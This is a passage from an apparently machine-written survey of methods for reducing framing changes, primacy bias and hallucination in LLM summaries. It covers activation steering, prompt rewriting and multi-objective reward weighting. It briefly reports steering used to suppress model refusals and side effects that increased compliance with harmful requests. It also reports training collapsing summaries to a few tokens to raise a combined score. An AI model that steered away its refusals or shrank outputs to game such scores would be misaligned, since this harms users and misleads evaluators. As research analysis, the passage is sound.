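Logit Steering and Activation Patching are forms of activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from inventing details when it summarises the tablet review. The developer first prepares contrast pairs, such as the same review with a faithful summary and with a summary that adds an invented fault. The model reads both, and a program records its activations at one layer. The program averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other:

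v = (average for faithful summaries) − (average for unfaithful summaries)

When the model later writes a summary, the program adds this difference vector to the activations h at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The strength α determines how far the activations move. If it's too low, the behaviour doesn't change, and if it's too high, the text may become incoherent.

In a toy example, a layer has only two numbers. If the average activations are (3, 1) for faithful summaries and (1, 2) for unfaithful ones, the difference vector is (2, −1). Adding this vector at α = 0.5 turns an activation of (2, 2) into (3, 1.5), which changes both numbers. If the second number also helps determine how long the model keeps writing, steering for faithfulness will change the summary's length.

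Real layers have thousands of numbers, but a model may represent many more concepts than that, so concepts have to share them. Researchers call this superposition. The contrast pairs can also mix concepts. If the summaries with invented details are also longer, for example, the vector will contain some of the difference between long and short texts.

Some methods remove a direction from a model's activations instead of adding one. Chand and colleagues used pairs such as "He is" and "She is", found the main direction in which their activations differed, and subtracted each activation's component along it. Logit Steering did this at the second-to-last layer, and Activation Patching did it at the last five layers.

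### Opposite effects on two kinds of hallucination

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure such side effects. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, aiming to reduce hallucination, social bias or the refusal of harmful requests. They then tested each steered model on 18 datasets.

Effectiveness measures how much of the possible improvement on the target a method achieves. With scores between 0 and 1, it is the average over the target's datasets of

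(steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 60% to 70% has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so the effectiveness is 25%. Entanglement measures how much everything else changes:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

Squaring prevents opposite changes from cancelling out. If one untargeted score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, entanglement is 10 points, although the average change is zero. Entanglement therefore includes good side effects as well as bad ones.

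The benchmark tests intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination separately. Intrinsic hallucination is close to the faithfulness hallucination described in earlier sections. In one intrinsic test, the model has to answer from a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, such as a passage stating that water has a smell. In others, it has to notice that a passage contradicts itself or doesn't contain the answer. The extrinsic test consists of factual questions based on Wikipedia, so it mostly measures factuality.

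CAA and PCA, two methods aimed at extrinsic hallucination, each improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the factual questions by roughly 50% over the baseline. But PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while CAA made it worse. A developer who tested only on the factual questions would have considered both methods successful.

The methods differ in how they calculate the vector and where they add it. CAA takes the difference between average activations on multiple-choice prompts and adds it only at the tokens after the user's instruction. PCA takes the main direction of variation in the activations and adds it at every token. Any of these differences could explain the result, and Siu and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. The CAA vector may have made the model rely more on its memory, which would help with factual questions but hurt when a passage contradicts that memory. A vector that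 made the model more cautious could help on both tests.

The next table shows effectiveness divided by entanglement for steering against hallucination. A negative value means that hallucination got worse on average.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
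| PCA | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 |

PCA had the best ratio on Llama and nearly the worst on Gemma, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another. Effectiveness is measured relative to the room for improvement and entanglement is not, so a ratio of 1 does not mean that the benefits and side effects are equal. Still, the ratios are low compared with those of ACE and DIM for suppressing refusals, which were between 4.6 and 9.7.

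Some side effects had no obvious connection to the fault being fixed. Steering against hallucination changed how often models agreed with left-leaning rather than right-leaning opinions, by up to 28% towards the left or 25% towards the right. Reducing intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma to the left and Llama to the right. Steering against social bias changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen unpredictably.

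Reasoning scores, however, changed by less than 2% on average whatever the target, so a developer who tested only a steered model's reasoning would miss most of these effects. The group also discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Without that filter, steering reduced hallucination more, but entanglement often more than doubled.

### Fewer errors in shorter captions

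A remedy can look better than it is if it also shortens the model's outputs. Suppose each statement in a summary independently has a 5% chance of being false. A summary with ten statements then has a 40% chance of containing at least one falsehood, and a summary with five has a 23% chance. The shorter summary looks more accurate, but its statements are no more reliable and it covers half as much.

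Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, found this kind of effect in two models that describe images, LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen-VL. They asked the models to describe 1,000 photographs in detail and counted the objects that each description mentioned correctly and incorrectly.

The paper that introduces MESA compares it with two existing methods, VTI and Nullu. VTI builds its vector from the difference between a model's activations for an image and for a damaged copy of it. Nullu uses examples with and without hallucinations to find directions to remove. MESA first learns a small disturbance of the image's representation that provokes hallucinations but leaves most of the model's word choices unchanged, then builds its vector from that disturbance.

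The table includes an estimate of what the change in length would do by itself. If every word has the same small chance of introducing a false object, then

expected share = 1 − (1 − s)^(L′/L)

where s is the original share of descriptions with a false object, L is the original average length and L′ is the new one.

| Model and method | Average length | Descriptions with a false object | Expected from length alone | Real objects mentioned |
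|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, unsteered | 98.7 | 48.8% | – | 77.7% |
| LLaVA, VTI | 80.3 | 40.7% | 42.0% | 75.1% |
| LLaVA, Nullu | 97.8 | 44.8% | 48.5% | 75.1% |
| LLaVA, MESA | 93.5 | 31.0% | 47.0% | 75.8% |
| Qwen-VL, unsteered | 82.4 | 38.7% | – | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL, VTI | 70.1 | 31.4% | 34.0% | 72.3% |
| Qwen-VL, Nullu | 81.0 | 34.2% | 38.2% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-VL, MESA | 83.7 | 29.0% | 39.2% | 72.7% |

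For LLaVA, VTI made descriptions about a fifth shorter. The shorter length accounts for an estimated 6.8 of the 8.1 percentage points by which the share of faulty descriptions fell. The share of object mentions that were false fell only from 13.4% to 12.0%, which also suggests that accuracy improved only modestly. For Qwen-VL, the share of false mentions fell from 14.3% to 9.3%, so VTI did more for that model than shorten its descriptions.

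The estimate is rough, since errors may be more common at the end of a description than at the beginning. Length doesn't fully explain increases in errors either. With a method called ICD, LLaVA produced its longest descriptions, at 103.7, and the highest share containing a false object, at 59.5%. The researchers suggest that the extra length is the reason, but the formula predicts only 50.5% at that length.

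To find out why VTI shortened the text, Zhang and colleagues examined the token that ends a description. At each step, a model scores every possible token and, with the setting they used, picks the one with the highest score. They calculated a margin by subtracting the end token's score from the best score of any other token. The model stops once this margin falls below zero. They fed the model the same text with and without steering, so that differences in earlier words couldn't affect the result. VTI reduced the margin throughout, which made the model more likely to stop early.

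Nullu left output length almost unchanged but increased the use of rare words. It also reduced LLaVA's coverage of real objects from 77.7% to 75.1%, as large a drop as VTI caused. Keeping length constant is therefore not enough to protect coverage.

MESA had the best results, showing that a model can produce far fewer false objects with only a small change in length. But it lowered LLaVA's coverage to 75.8%, and stronger steering lowered it further. The steering strength was chosen for this benchmark to balance hallucination against coverage, so the advantage may be smaller on texts or images it wasn't tuned for.

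### Order, framing and random vectors

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, come closer to framing and primacy, although they tested decisions instead of summaries. They divided cognitive biases into four families:

- judgment, such as relying on an irrelevant starting number
- information processing, which they tested by changing the order of two options
- social bias, such as using a stereotype to fill in missing information
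- response bias, such as favouring the first answer in a list

In the information-processing test, a model chose the better of two answers, then chose again with the answers in the opposite order. The choice depended on the order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B.

The group first tried adding warnings to the prompts. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on the social questions rose by 5.9 percentage points, but accuracy on the judgment questions fell by 4.4. A warning to ignore presentation order barely changed the order bias. On opinion questions, a measure of how independent the answers were of position rose by 40.5 points. This is hard to interpret because the researchers also shuffled the options. If the most popular answer often came first in the original order, shuffling alone would reduce the apparent preference for the first option.

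Within the judgment family, the same kind of warning reduced some biases and worsened others. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the model's choice when the question contained nothing to trigger the bias. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3% on the framing effect. It fell from 30.8% to 19.2% on negativity bias, the tendency to give bad information too much weight, and from 42.8% to 21.8% on hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. A warning can therefore make a model less sensitive to wording but more sensitive to bad news, and both changes affect how it summarizes a mixed review.

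The researchers then steered Llama and Qwen by subtracting a vector for each family. They reported that bias fell by 26% to 32% and that Llama's loss of ability was negligible, but these two results come from different steering strengths. The large reductions for Llama needed strengths between 1.6 and 3.0. They tested its abilities on 25 benchmarks at a strength of only 0.1, where bias fell by 5% to 9%.

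Steering Qwen against social or response bias lowered its average benchmark score by about one percentage point or less. Steering against information-processing bias lowered it by 10.8 points, and steering against judgment bias lowered it by 19.0 points, including a drop of 50.5 points on medical questions. The latter two families of bias needed much stronger steering, so the larger drops could come from the strength of the steering rather than the kind of bias.

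A vector built for one family of biases reduced bias in the other families almost as much as in its own, by 0.13 compared with 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence for a joint mitigation, because random vectors worked about as well. At a strength of 1.5, none of the eight comparisons between a learned vector and random ones showed a significant difference, and in three of them the random vectors did slightly better. Those three comparisons contradict Huang and colleagues' claim that the learned vectors were consistently better by a small margin.

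More likely, any strong disturbance lowers the bias score. The score is the share of answers that show the bias, so a model that can no longer follow the question may get a better score. In an early trial with ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5. The final settings did less damage, but a lower bias score still isn't enough to show that a model has become less biased.

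### From these experiments to framing and primacy

A remedy for hallucination would probably affect framing and primacy bias most directly by changing the length of the output. In the tablet example, the summary ends with the customer returning the product. If steering made the model stop one sentence earlier, the summary would contain fewer statements that could be false, but it would also sound more favourable and omit the most important point from the end of the review. The primacy score ignores the last third of a source, so it might not reflect the omission.

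Conversely, a remedy for primacy bias could increase hallucination. If it makes a summary longer to cover more of the source, the model has more chances to state something unsupported. This could happen even if the two distortions share no internal representation, so prompts and methods that split the source could also cause it.

The evidence for a side effect inside the model is weaker. Positive and negative wording might share activations with confidence or caution, in which case steering against hallucination would change the tone. Siu and colleagues found that steering against hallucination can change which political opinions a model endorses. But a summariser could still report other people's opinions accurately even if its own answers had changed.

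Steering directly against framing changes would probably have the same drawback that Weighted Token Decoding had with interviews, because a single vector pushes every summary in the same direction.

Even the direction of a side effect on primacy bias is hard to predict. Adding the same vector at every token doesn't directly favour any part of the source and leaves the causal mask in place, but it could still change which tokens the model attends to in later layers. The order test in *CogBias* can't settle this, because a model may choose between two answers without summarising either, and random vectors had a similar effect.

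The rates in these studies can't be carried over either. The 31.5% that Chand and colleagues found, for example, is not an estimate of how often a remedy for hallucination would change a summary's framing. Their four categories are all social stereotypes, which may overlap more than tone and factual accuracy do. They also measured the probabilities of ready-made sentences, whereas small changes can compound as a model writes a long summary.

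*SteeringSafety* also includes a test for "sneaking", which is closer to framing. A user asks the model to rephrase an opinion, and GPT-4o judges whether the model has subtly changed the user's position. Running this test on models steered against hallucination, and comparing outputs of similar length, would give a more relevant estimate than the stereotype scores. The benchmark has no test for whether a summary favours the beginning of its source.

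## Methods aimed at several distortions

Most of the methods described so far aim at one fault and affect others only by accident. Some researchers have tried to correct several faults with a single method, but rarely the combination of framing changes, primacy bias and hallucination in summaries. Their results are useful here to the extent that their tests resemble that problem.

### Rewriting the prompt

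*Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called self-help, in which a model rewrites a prompt to remove anything that may bias its decision, then answers the new version. Each question therefore takes two model calls instead of one. The group built a set of 13,465 prompts to test for biases in decisions, and reported that self-help reduced these biases without hand-written examples for each one.

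Abeer Alessa belonged to that group and later adapted the idea to summaries as Self-Help Debias, one of her eighteen methods.

Self-help rewrites every prompt once, whether or not the prompt needs it. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, replaced this with a cycle, self-adaptive cognitive debiasing (SACD):

1. The model splits the prompt into sentences and judges whether each may contain a bias. If it finds none, it answers the prompt as it stands.
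2. If it finds any, it names the biases and gives its reasons.
3. It rewrites the prompt to remove them, keeping the task the same, and returns to the first step.

The researchers tested the method on questions about finance, medicine and law, adding sentences that pushed the model towards a wrong answer. One sentence claimed that most people choose the wrong option (bandwagon bias). Another claimed that the wrong option is the answer to 70% of the questions (availability bias). A third threatened severe punishment for choosing the right option by mistake (loss aversion). The hardest test combined several of these sentences in one prompt.

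The table shows GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on the finance questions, from an early version of the paper that calls the method "self-debiasing".

| Bias in the prompt | No method | Self-help | SACD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 81.8% | 83.0% |
| Availability | 69.2% | 82.2% | 84.0% |
| Bandwagon | 46.8% | 36.8% | 86.0% |
| Loss aversion | 79.8% | 83.8% | 86.2% |
| Several | 1.6% | 45.6% | 84.8% |

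SACD did far better than self-help on prompts with several biases. But on prompts with none, it reduced accuracy by 14 points, even though its first step is supposed to leave such prompts unchanged. The model presumably flagged harmless sentences and rewrote them. The main tables in the later version of the paper omit the no-bias test.

That loss matters because many real prompts contain no bias. Averaged over the three single-bias tests, SACD raised accuracy by about 20 points. If a share q of prompts contained one such bias and the rest contained none, the method would break even when

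20q = 14(1 − q)

which gives a q of about 41%. With fewer biased prompts than that, GPT-3.5-turbo would do better on these questions without the method.

Stronger models gain less from the extra steps. On legal questions with several biases, GPT-4o scored 9% with no method, 85% with self-help and 94% with SACD. With one bias, self-help averaged 92.7% and SACD 94.0%. GPT-4o's scores are all whole numbers, which suggests a test of only 100 questions. If so, even the nine-point difference between self-help and SACD is about two standard errors.

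Repeating the cycle helps mostly when there are several biases to find. When Lyu and colleagues removed the first step, which also stopped the cycle from repeating, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy with several biases fell from 84.8% to 64.8% in finance and from 78.4% to 43.2% in law. With one bias, the finance results did not get worse. Most of the benefit came from the first cycle, which raised average accuracy in finance by 26.9 points, while later cycles added 9.0. If each step takes one call, three full cycles and the final answer take ten calls.

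In these tests, the model should ignore every sentence the researchers added, whereas the opinionated sentences in a review are part of the content to be summarised. A model that applied SACD to the tablet review might flag "Also a battery hog" as loaded language and soften it, changing the framing before it started the summary. The method would be safer if it rewrote only the user's instruction, not the source.

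### Biases that a model fails to detect

A method that must detect a bias before correcting it can correct only the biases it detects. In *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, presented in May 2026, Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues tested how well models recognise three kinds of misleading hint in yes/no questions. Each hint attributed a wrong answer to a recent news article, to everyone else, or to the user ("I think the answer is X").

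QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, did best at identifying the type of hint. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 1.00 for popular opinion and 0.91 for the news article, but only 0.12 for the user's own view, which QwQ often classified as no bias. The user's view also reduced the models' accuracy more than either of the other hints.

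The researchers then had QwQ write a warning about the bias and placed it after the hint. Accuracy recovered for all five models tested, but it recovered least when the hint was the user's own view. That is a bad sign for catching framing changes, because a summary that is slightly too warm probably resembles a user's polite suggestion more than an open appeal to popular opinion.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did better with both a hint and a warning than with neither. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues suggest that the warning led to more reflective reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that the models distrusted the hint and chose the other answer, which was always correct because there were only two answers and the hint always named the wrong one. A test in which half the hints were correct would distinguish between the two explanations.

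### One edit for two kinds of hallucination

SPACE is a form of activation steering that targets factuality and faithfulness together. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Two Birds with One Stone* after finding that methods for one kind of hallucination can make the other worse. They compared it with TruthX, which edits activations to make answers more factual, and context-aware decoding (CAD), which makes a model rely more on the text it receives. They also finetuned the model on data from each of their two tests. The table shows results for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, where higher scores are better.

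| Method | Factuality | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 57.6 | 17.4 |
| TruthX | 63.6 | 5.8 |
| CAD | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Finetuning on factuality data | 62.5 | 12.7 |
| Finetuning on faithfulness data | 46.1 | 23.7 |
| SPACE | 67.1 | 26.1 |

Each of the other four methods improved the score it targeted and worsened the other. This is the clearest example in the literature covered so far of a trade-off between two distortions, although both are kinds of hallucination.

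The factuality score comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by refusing to answer. The faithfulness score comes from questions about how parts of a text relate to each other, based on the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of annotated texts. This score multiplies together accuracy on two kinds of question and the consistency of the answers.

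A toy model shows how a trade-off can arise and how an edit might avoid it. Suppose a layer has two numbers, a and b, and that

factuality = 2a − b

faithfulness = 2b − a

The most direct way to raise factuality is to add (2, −1) to the activation, which raises factuality by 5 but lowers faithfulness by 4. Adding (−1, 2) raises faithfulness by 5 but lowers factuality by 4. Adding (1, 1) raises both by 1.

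To raise both scores by 5 along the shared direction, the program has to add (5, 5), a step of length 7.1, compared with 2.2 for (2, −1). The longer step causes more disturbance to whatever else the two numbers represent. A shared direction may also not exist. If factuality were a − b and faithfulness were b − a, every gain in one would be an equal loss in the other.

SPACE looks for a shared direction in a real model in four steps:

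1. The model reads questions with right and wrong answers from both tests, while a program records the activations of every attention head. Each layer has many such heads, which carry out its attention in parallel.
2. For each head, small classifiers called probes learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers keep only the heads that rank among the best for both factuality and faithfulness.
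3. A clustering program groups the activations. The researchers take the average activation where the factuality and faithfulness clusters overlap, subtract the average elsewhere, and use the difference to train a direction for each head.
4. As the model writes, the program adds these directions to the output of each layer.

The change to a layer's output is

α × Σ sθ

where the sum covers the selected heads. For each head, θ is the direction and s measures how widely the recorded activations spread along it, so a head that normally varies a lot gets a larger push. The strength α applies to all of them. The probes and directions take time to train, but adding the vectors afterwards costs little. The method needs access to the inside of the model, so an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot could not apply it.

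Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that the factuality and faithfulness regions of a model's activations must overlap. It assumes that if v is any factual activation and u any faithful one, the mixture

w = λv + (1 − λ)u

is both factual and faithful for every λ from 0 to 1. But when λ is 1, w is simply v, so the assumption already makes every factual activation faithful. When λ is 0, it makes every faithful activation factual. The two regions would then be identical, leaving no room for the trade-off that the method is meant to solve.

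The experiments are better evidence. SPACE did worse when it used heads that mattered for either goal instead of both. It also did worse with random directions in place of learned ones, whereas in *CogBias* random vectors worked about as well as learned ones. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, SPACE beat the best competing method for each score, 75.8 to 64.6 on factuality and 44.6 to 33.2 on faithfulness.

The gains on three other models were 3.0 to 7.3 points for factuality but only 2.1 to 2.4 for faithfulness. The group trained SPACE on a fifth of the data from each test and evaluated it on the rest, so the results don't show how well it would work on other kinds of text.

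LLaMA2's share of truthful answers rose from 66.9% to 71.2% and its share of informative answers from 86.1% to 94.2%, so more of the factuality gain came from informativeness than from truthfulness. Wang and colleagues did not test summaries, and they measured neither framing nor primacy bias.

### Several vectors and conditional steering

A more direct way to target several faults is multi-attribute steering, which adds a separate vector for each:

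h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃

The vectors can partly cancel each other. In the toy model, adding both (2, −1) and (−1, 2) moves the activation by (1, 1). Each score rises by only 1, although each vector alone would have raised its target score by 5. A developer therefore can't choose the strengths one at a time. Trying five strengths for each of three vectors means testing 125 combinations, and the best one may differ between models.

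Conditional steering addresses a different problem, which is that an ordinary steering vector changes every output, including those that needed no correction. A program first compares the prompt's activations h with a condition vector c and steers only if

(h · c) / (|h| |c|) > τ

The left side is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and τ is a threshold. Suppose c is (1, 0) and τ is 0.8. An activation of (3, 1) has a similarity of 0.95, so the program steers the model. An activation of (1, 2) has a similarity of 0.45, so the program does not steer the model. The comparison adds very little computation.

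Siu and colleagues compared conditional steering with their standard filtered setup and with unfiltered steering. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three and added only minor side effects. Its best reported result was a 54.5% reduction in hallucination for Gemma-2-2B on passages that contradict themselves.

Conditional steering worked less well against social bias. The prompts that needed correction were too similar to the ordinary prompts used to calibrate the threshold, so the program steered the model when it should not have. Some side effects also remained, because the threshold limits when a vector is applied but not what else it changes. Conditionally steering Llama-3.1-8B against intrinsic hallucination made it comply with more harmful requests, show more explicit bias against social groups and do worse on moral questions.

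A condition might keep framing corrections from pushing every summary the same way. A program could use the tone of the source to choose between two vectors, one to stop complaints from becoming milder and one to stop praise from fading. Siu and colleagues did not test this. It would probably be least reliable for mixed texts such as the tablet review, which would fall close to the threshold.

### Consistent answers and faithful tone

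Some methods that appear to target framing have a different goal. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, studied whether a model's social bias depends on how a user words a question. A model might reject the stereotype that men are more rational than women but accept that women are more emotional than men. The researchers measure this with framing disparity:

FD = (bias on positively worded prompts) − (bias on negatively worded prompts)

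A bias score above zero means that answers tend to follow the stereotype, and a score below zero that they tend to go against it. On questions about disability, Llama-3.2-3B scored −13.3 with positive wording and 28.1 with negative wording, a disparity of −41.4 (the first score minus the second).

DeFrame calls the model four times per question. The model answers the question, rewrites it with the opposite wording, writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly and consistently, and revises its first answer to follow the guideline. The other prompting methods in the comparison take one to three calls.

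Across eight models, DeFrame reduced framing disparity by 92% and bias by 93% on BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social groups. The test used only questions that leave out the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer was always "Unknown". A model that answered "Unknown" to everything would have no bias and no disparity. The test doesn't measure whether DeFrame also makes models answer "Unknown" when the text contains the answer.

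On an open-ended test, DeFrame reduced Llama-3.1-8B's harmful responses from 4.7% to 1.7%. The gap between positive and negative wording fell from 3.1 points to 1.7, partly because harmful responses were rarer overall. The published averages and gaps imply that harmful responses were about twice as common with positive wording as with negative wording before DeFrame (6.3% versus 3.2%) and nearly three times as common afterwards (2.6% versus 0.9%). The relative effect of wording therefore grew, though the ratio is uncertain with rates this low.

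Even perfect consistency of this kind would not prevent framing changes in summaries. If x⁺ and x⁻ are positive and negative wordings of a question, the goal of DeFrame is roughly

answer(x⁺) = answer(x⁻)

A summariser that preserves the framing of a source x has to satisfy

tone(summary of x) = tone(x)

These conditions conflict if x⁺ is a favourable review and x⁻ is an unfavourable one, because summaries with the same tone can match at most one of them. On a test with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews, a summariser whose tone never varied would have a framing-change score of at least 50%.

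Lim and colleagues compare questions that should have the same answer however the user phrases them. The wording of a review, however, carries information, because the tone is part of what the customer wanted to communicate. DeFrame could still help with the wording of the user's question. Someone who asks whether the tablet is worth buying should get the same account of the review as someone who asks whether it is a waste of money.

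### Counting opinions before summarising

The REFER method (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) comes closer to preserving a source's tone. Before summarising a group of eight product reviews, the model had to count how many were positive and how many negative. For a group of 30 political tweets, it had to count how many took each side. If six of eight reviews are positive, a proportional summary with four sentences of opinion would have three positive sentences and one negative.

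The idea comes from research in psychology showing that people often reason better about "six out of eight" than about a probability of 75%. The basic version needs only a longer prompt. A version in which several copies of the model check and edit each other's output takes more compute and had mixed results.

One of the main measures compares the mix of opinions in a summary with the mix in its sources, so lower scores are better. With step-by-step reasoning, adding the count lowered the score on reviews from 34.8 to 30.7 for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 30.2 to 25.9 for GPT-4o-mini. It raised the score from 25.5 to 30.0 for Llama 3-8B and from 27.0 to 28.0 for Llama 3-70B. On the tweets, however, the 70B model improved from 38.4 to 33.0. (The caption of the results table labels increases as improvements, but the discussion treats decreases as improvements, which fits the measure.)

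In one example that Huang and colleagues examined, the 8B model skipped the count and began describing the product, while the 70B model counted first. Giving the models the true counts produced the most balanced summaries, so at least some of the remaining error comes from the counting. A separate program that classified the reviews and passed on the totals might work better than asking the model to count, if it classified them accurately.

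Counting works less well for a single text such as the tablet review, because a summary in the right proportions could still omit the verdict. The study did not test whether the summaries contained unsupported claims or favoured the reviews that came first.

### Claim checks and combined rewards

A program can also correct a summary after the model has written it, by splitting it into single claims, comparing each with the source, and removing or rewriting those the source does not support. Researchers have already used the first two steps for measurement. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini split summaries into simple statements for scoring, and Wan and colleagues used MiniCheck to compare sentences with source documents.

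This kind of check targets only faithfulness. It would not correct the framing change in the tablet summary, and it would accept a summary that contained only the opening praise. Removing claims can also cause a framing change. If the model attributed the battery problem to the wrong device and the program deleted the sentence instead of correcting it, the summary would contain one fewer complaint.

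Developers can target several faults at once by rewarding a model for several properties, but the result depends on how they combine the scores. Suppose one summary scores 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.9 for coverage and 0.2 for tone, and another scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. The first has the higher sum, 2.1 to 2.0, although it badly distorts the tone. The second has the higher product, 0.29 to 0.18. Neither formula corrects for errors in the scores, so training a model to lower the primacy score of Alessa and colleagues might make its summaries less variable instead of making it use the whole source.

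### How the methods cover the three distortions

The table lists the closest test that the researchers behind each method reported for each distortion.

| Method | Framing change | Primacy bias | Hallucination | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-help | None in summaries | None in summaries | None | Two calls |
| SACD | None in summaries | None | None | Up to about ten calls for three cycles |
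| Bias warnings | None in summaries | None | None | Extra calls to detect the bias and write the warning |
| SPACE | None | None | Factual questions and questions about a text | Training, and access to activations |
| Conditional steering | Changes to a user's opinion when rewording it, as a side effect | None | Factual questions and questions about a passage | Calibration, and access to activations |
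| DeFrame | Consistency across wordings of a question | None | None | Four calls |
| REFER | Balance of opinions in summaries | None | None | A longer prompt |

None of these studies tested a method on all three distortions in the same summaries. SPACE has the best evidence of reducing two related faults at once, but both are kinds of hallucination. REFER is the only method in the table that its developers tested on the tone of summaries. Primacy bias is the largest gap. Even the two methods from Alessa and colleagues that target both framing and primacy bias never reduced primacy bias.

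Developers could address at least tone and hallucination by combining methods that act at different points, for example by using REFER's prompt with a model that SPACE has modified. But REFER depends on the model counting the opinions in its source correctly, and the results for TruthX show that steering can make a model worse at answering questions about a text. Developers would have to test REFER and SPACE together to find out whether the steering had made the count less accurate.

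## What a combined mitigation would have to achieve

Researchers need to define success before testing a combination such as REFER and SPACE. Lower scores on the existing measures aren't enough, because a summary can improve on a measure while becoming less useful to its reader.

### A target for each distortion

To avoid framing changes, the summary should keep the source's sentiment at the same strength. A reader of the tablet summary should understand that the customer was disappointed but liked some of the features, whichever label GPT-4o-mini gives the text.

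For primacy bias, the summary should select points by importance and not by position. To measure this, several people could mark the important points in each source, and researchers could then calculate

position gap = (share of important points kept from the first third) − (share kept from the other two thirds)

Suppose people mark four important points in the first third of an interview and eight in the rest. A summary that keeps three of the early points and six of the later ones has a gap of zero, because it keeps 75% of each group. A summary that keeps all four early points but only four of the later ones has a gap of 50 percentage points. Unlike the primacy score of Alessa and colleagues, this measure includes the end of the source and accounts for importance.

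For hallucination, a summary should state only what its source supports, and an answer about the world should state only what reliable knowledge supports.

These targets can conflict when the source is wrong, because a faithful summary repeats the mistake. Attributing claims to the source resolves most of the conflict. If the customer wrongly wrote that the tablet can't play music, the summary could attribute that claim to the customer, and a separate note could correct it. A program checking the summary would then have to compare the attributed claim with the review and the note with an outside source.

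A slanted source causes a similar problem for tone. In their study of political news, Huang and colleagues scored the share of sentences with a neutral tone and how closely the sentiment towards people and organisations matched the sources. If an article attacks a senator throughout, a summary can't do well on both measures. They also scored equal and proportional representation of political views, which conflict whenever the sources are unbalanced. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to choose between neutrality or balance and fidelity to the source. For a single review or article, keeping the attitude and attributing it ("the article accuses the senator of...") seems best, because a neutral version would mislead a reader who wants to know what the article argues.

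### Weighted sums

Developers can combine several goals into one number with a weighted sum. With scores r for tone, coverage and accuracy, and weights w that add up to one,

total = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses this form for training, subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and represents each user's preferences with a different set of weights.

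The weights should reflect how much harm each distortion does. If a framing change cost shoppers an average of $1 and an unsupported claim cost them $3, one unsupported claim should count as much as three framing changes. Nobody has such figures. Cheng and colleagues define harm as the payoff a reader loses because of the wording, which could provide a common scale if someone measured it for all three distortions.

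Even with good weights, a fixed sum can miss a useful compromise. Suppose method A reduces only framing changes, by 10 points, method B reduces only hallucination, also by 10 points, and method C reduces each by 4 points. If framing has weight w and hallucination has weight 1 − w, A scores 10w and B scores 10(1 − w), so at least one of them scores 5 or more. C always scores 4, so it never ranks first. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes this limit of fixed weights and adjusts the weights during training instead.

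Training on a combined score can also improve the easiest goal at the expense of the rest. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared nine ways of combining goals on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When they used a weighted sum to train a model to summarise, faithfulness rose, but coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054 and the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, which left very little room for a false claim.

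A toy example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a model writes either a long summary with a faithfulness of 0.80 and a coverage of 0.25, or a tiny one with 1.00 and 0.10. With equal weights, the long summary's total is 0.525 and the tiny one's is 0.55. In a simplified version of training that Lu and Jiang analyse, each step changes the odds of the tiny summary by

new log-odds = old log-odds + η × (0.55 − 0.525)

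where η is the step size. If the model starts by writing the tiny summary 10% of the time and η is 10, the share rises to 58% after ten steps and 94% after twenty. The average total improves at every step, while average coverage falls from 0.235 to 0.109.

The real collapse probably has a further cause. According to the theory, a goal gets worse when its score is negatively correlated with the total across a model's possible outputs. But Lu and Jiang found this negative correlation for coverage on only about 2% of training prompts. Their remedy, which gives more weight to a goal falling behind, did not prevent the collapse either.

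The damage also depended on the model. On maths problems, where the goals were accuracy, clarity and brevity, accuracy suffered in 19 of 30 training runs, and 18 of those involved two closely related Qwen models. For one of the two, training on accuracy alone ended at 53.5% accuracy, compared with 35.9% for training on a weighted sum of all three goals. A mathematical guarantee does not ensure a good result either. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) introduced PAMA, which provably converges to a point where no small change improves every goal at once, but it failed to learn in Lu and Jiang's maths tests.

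### Pareto improvements and margins

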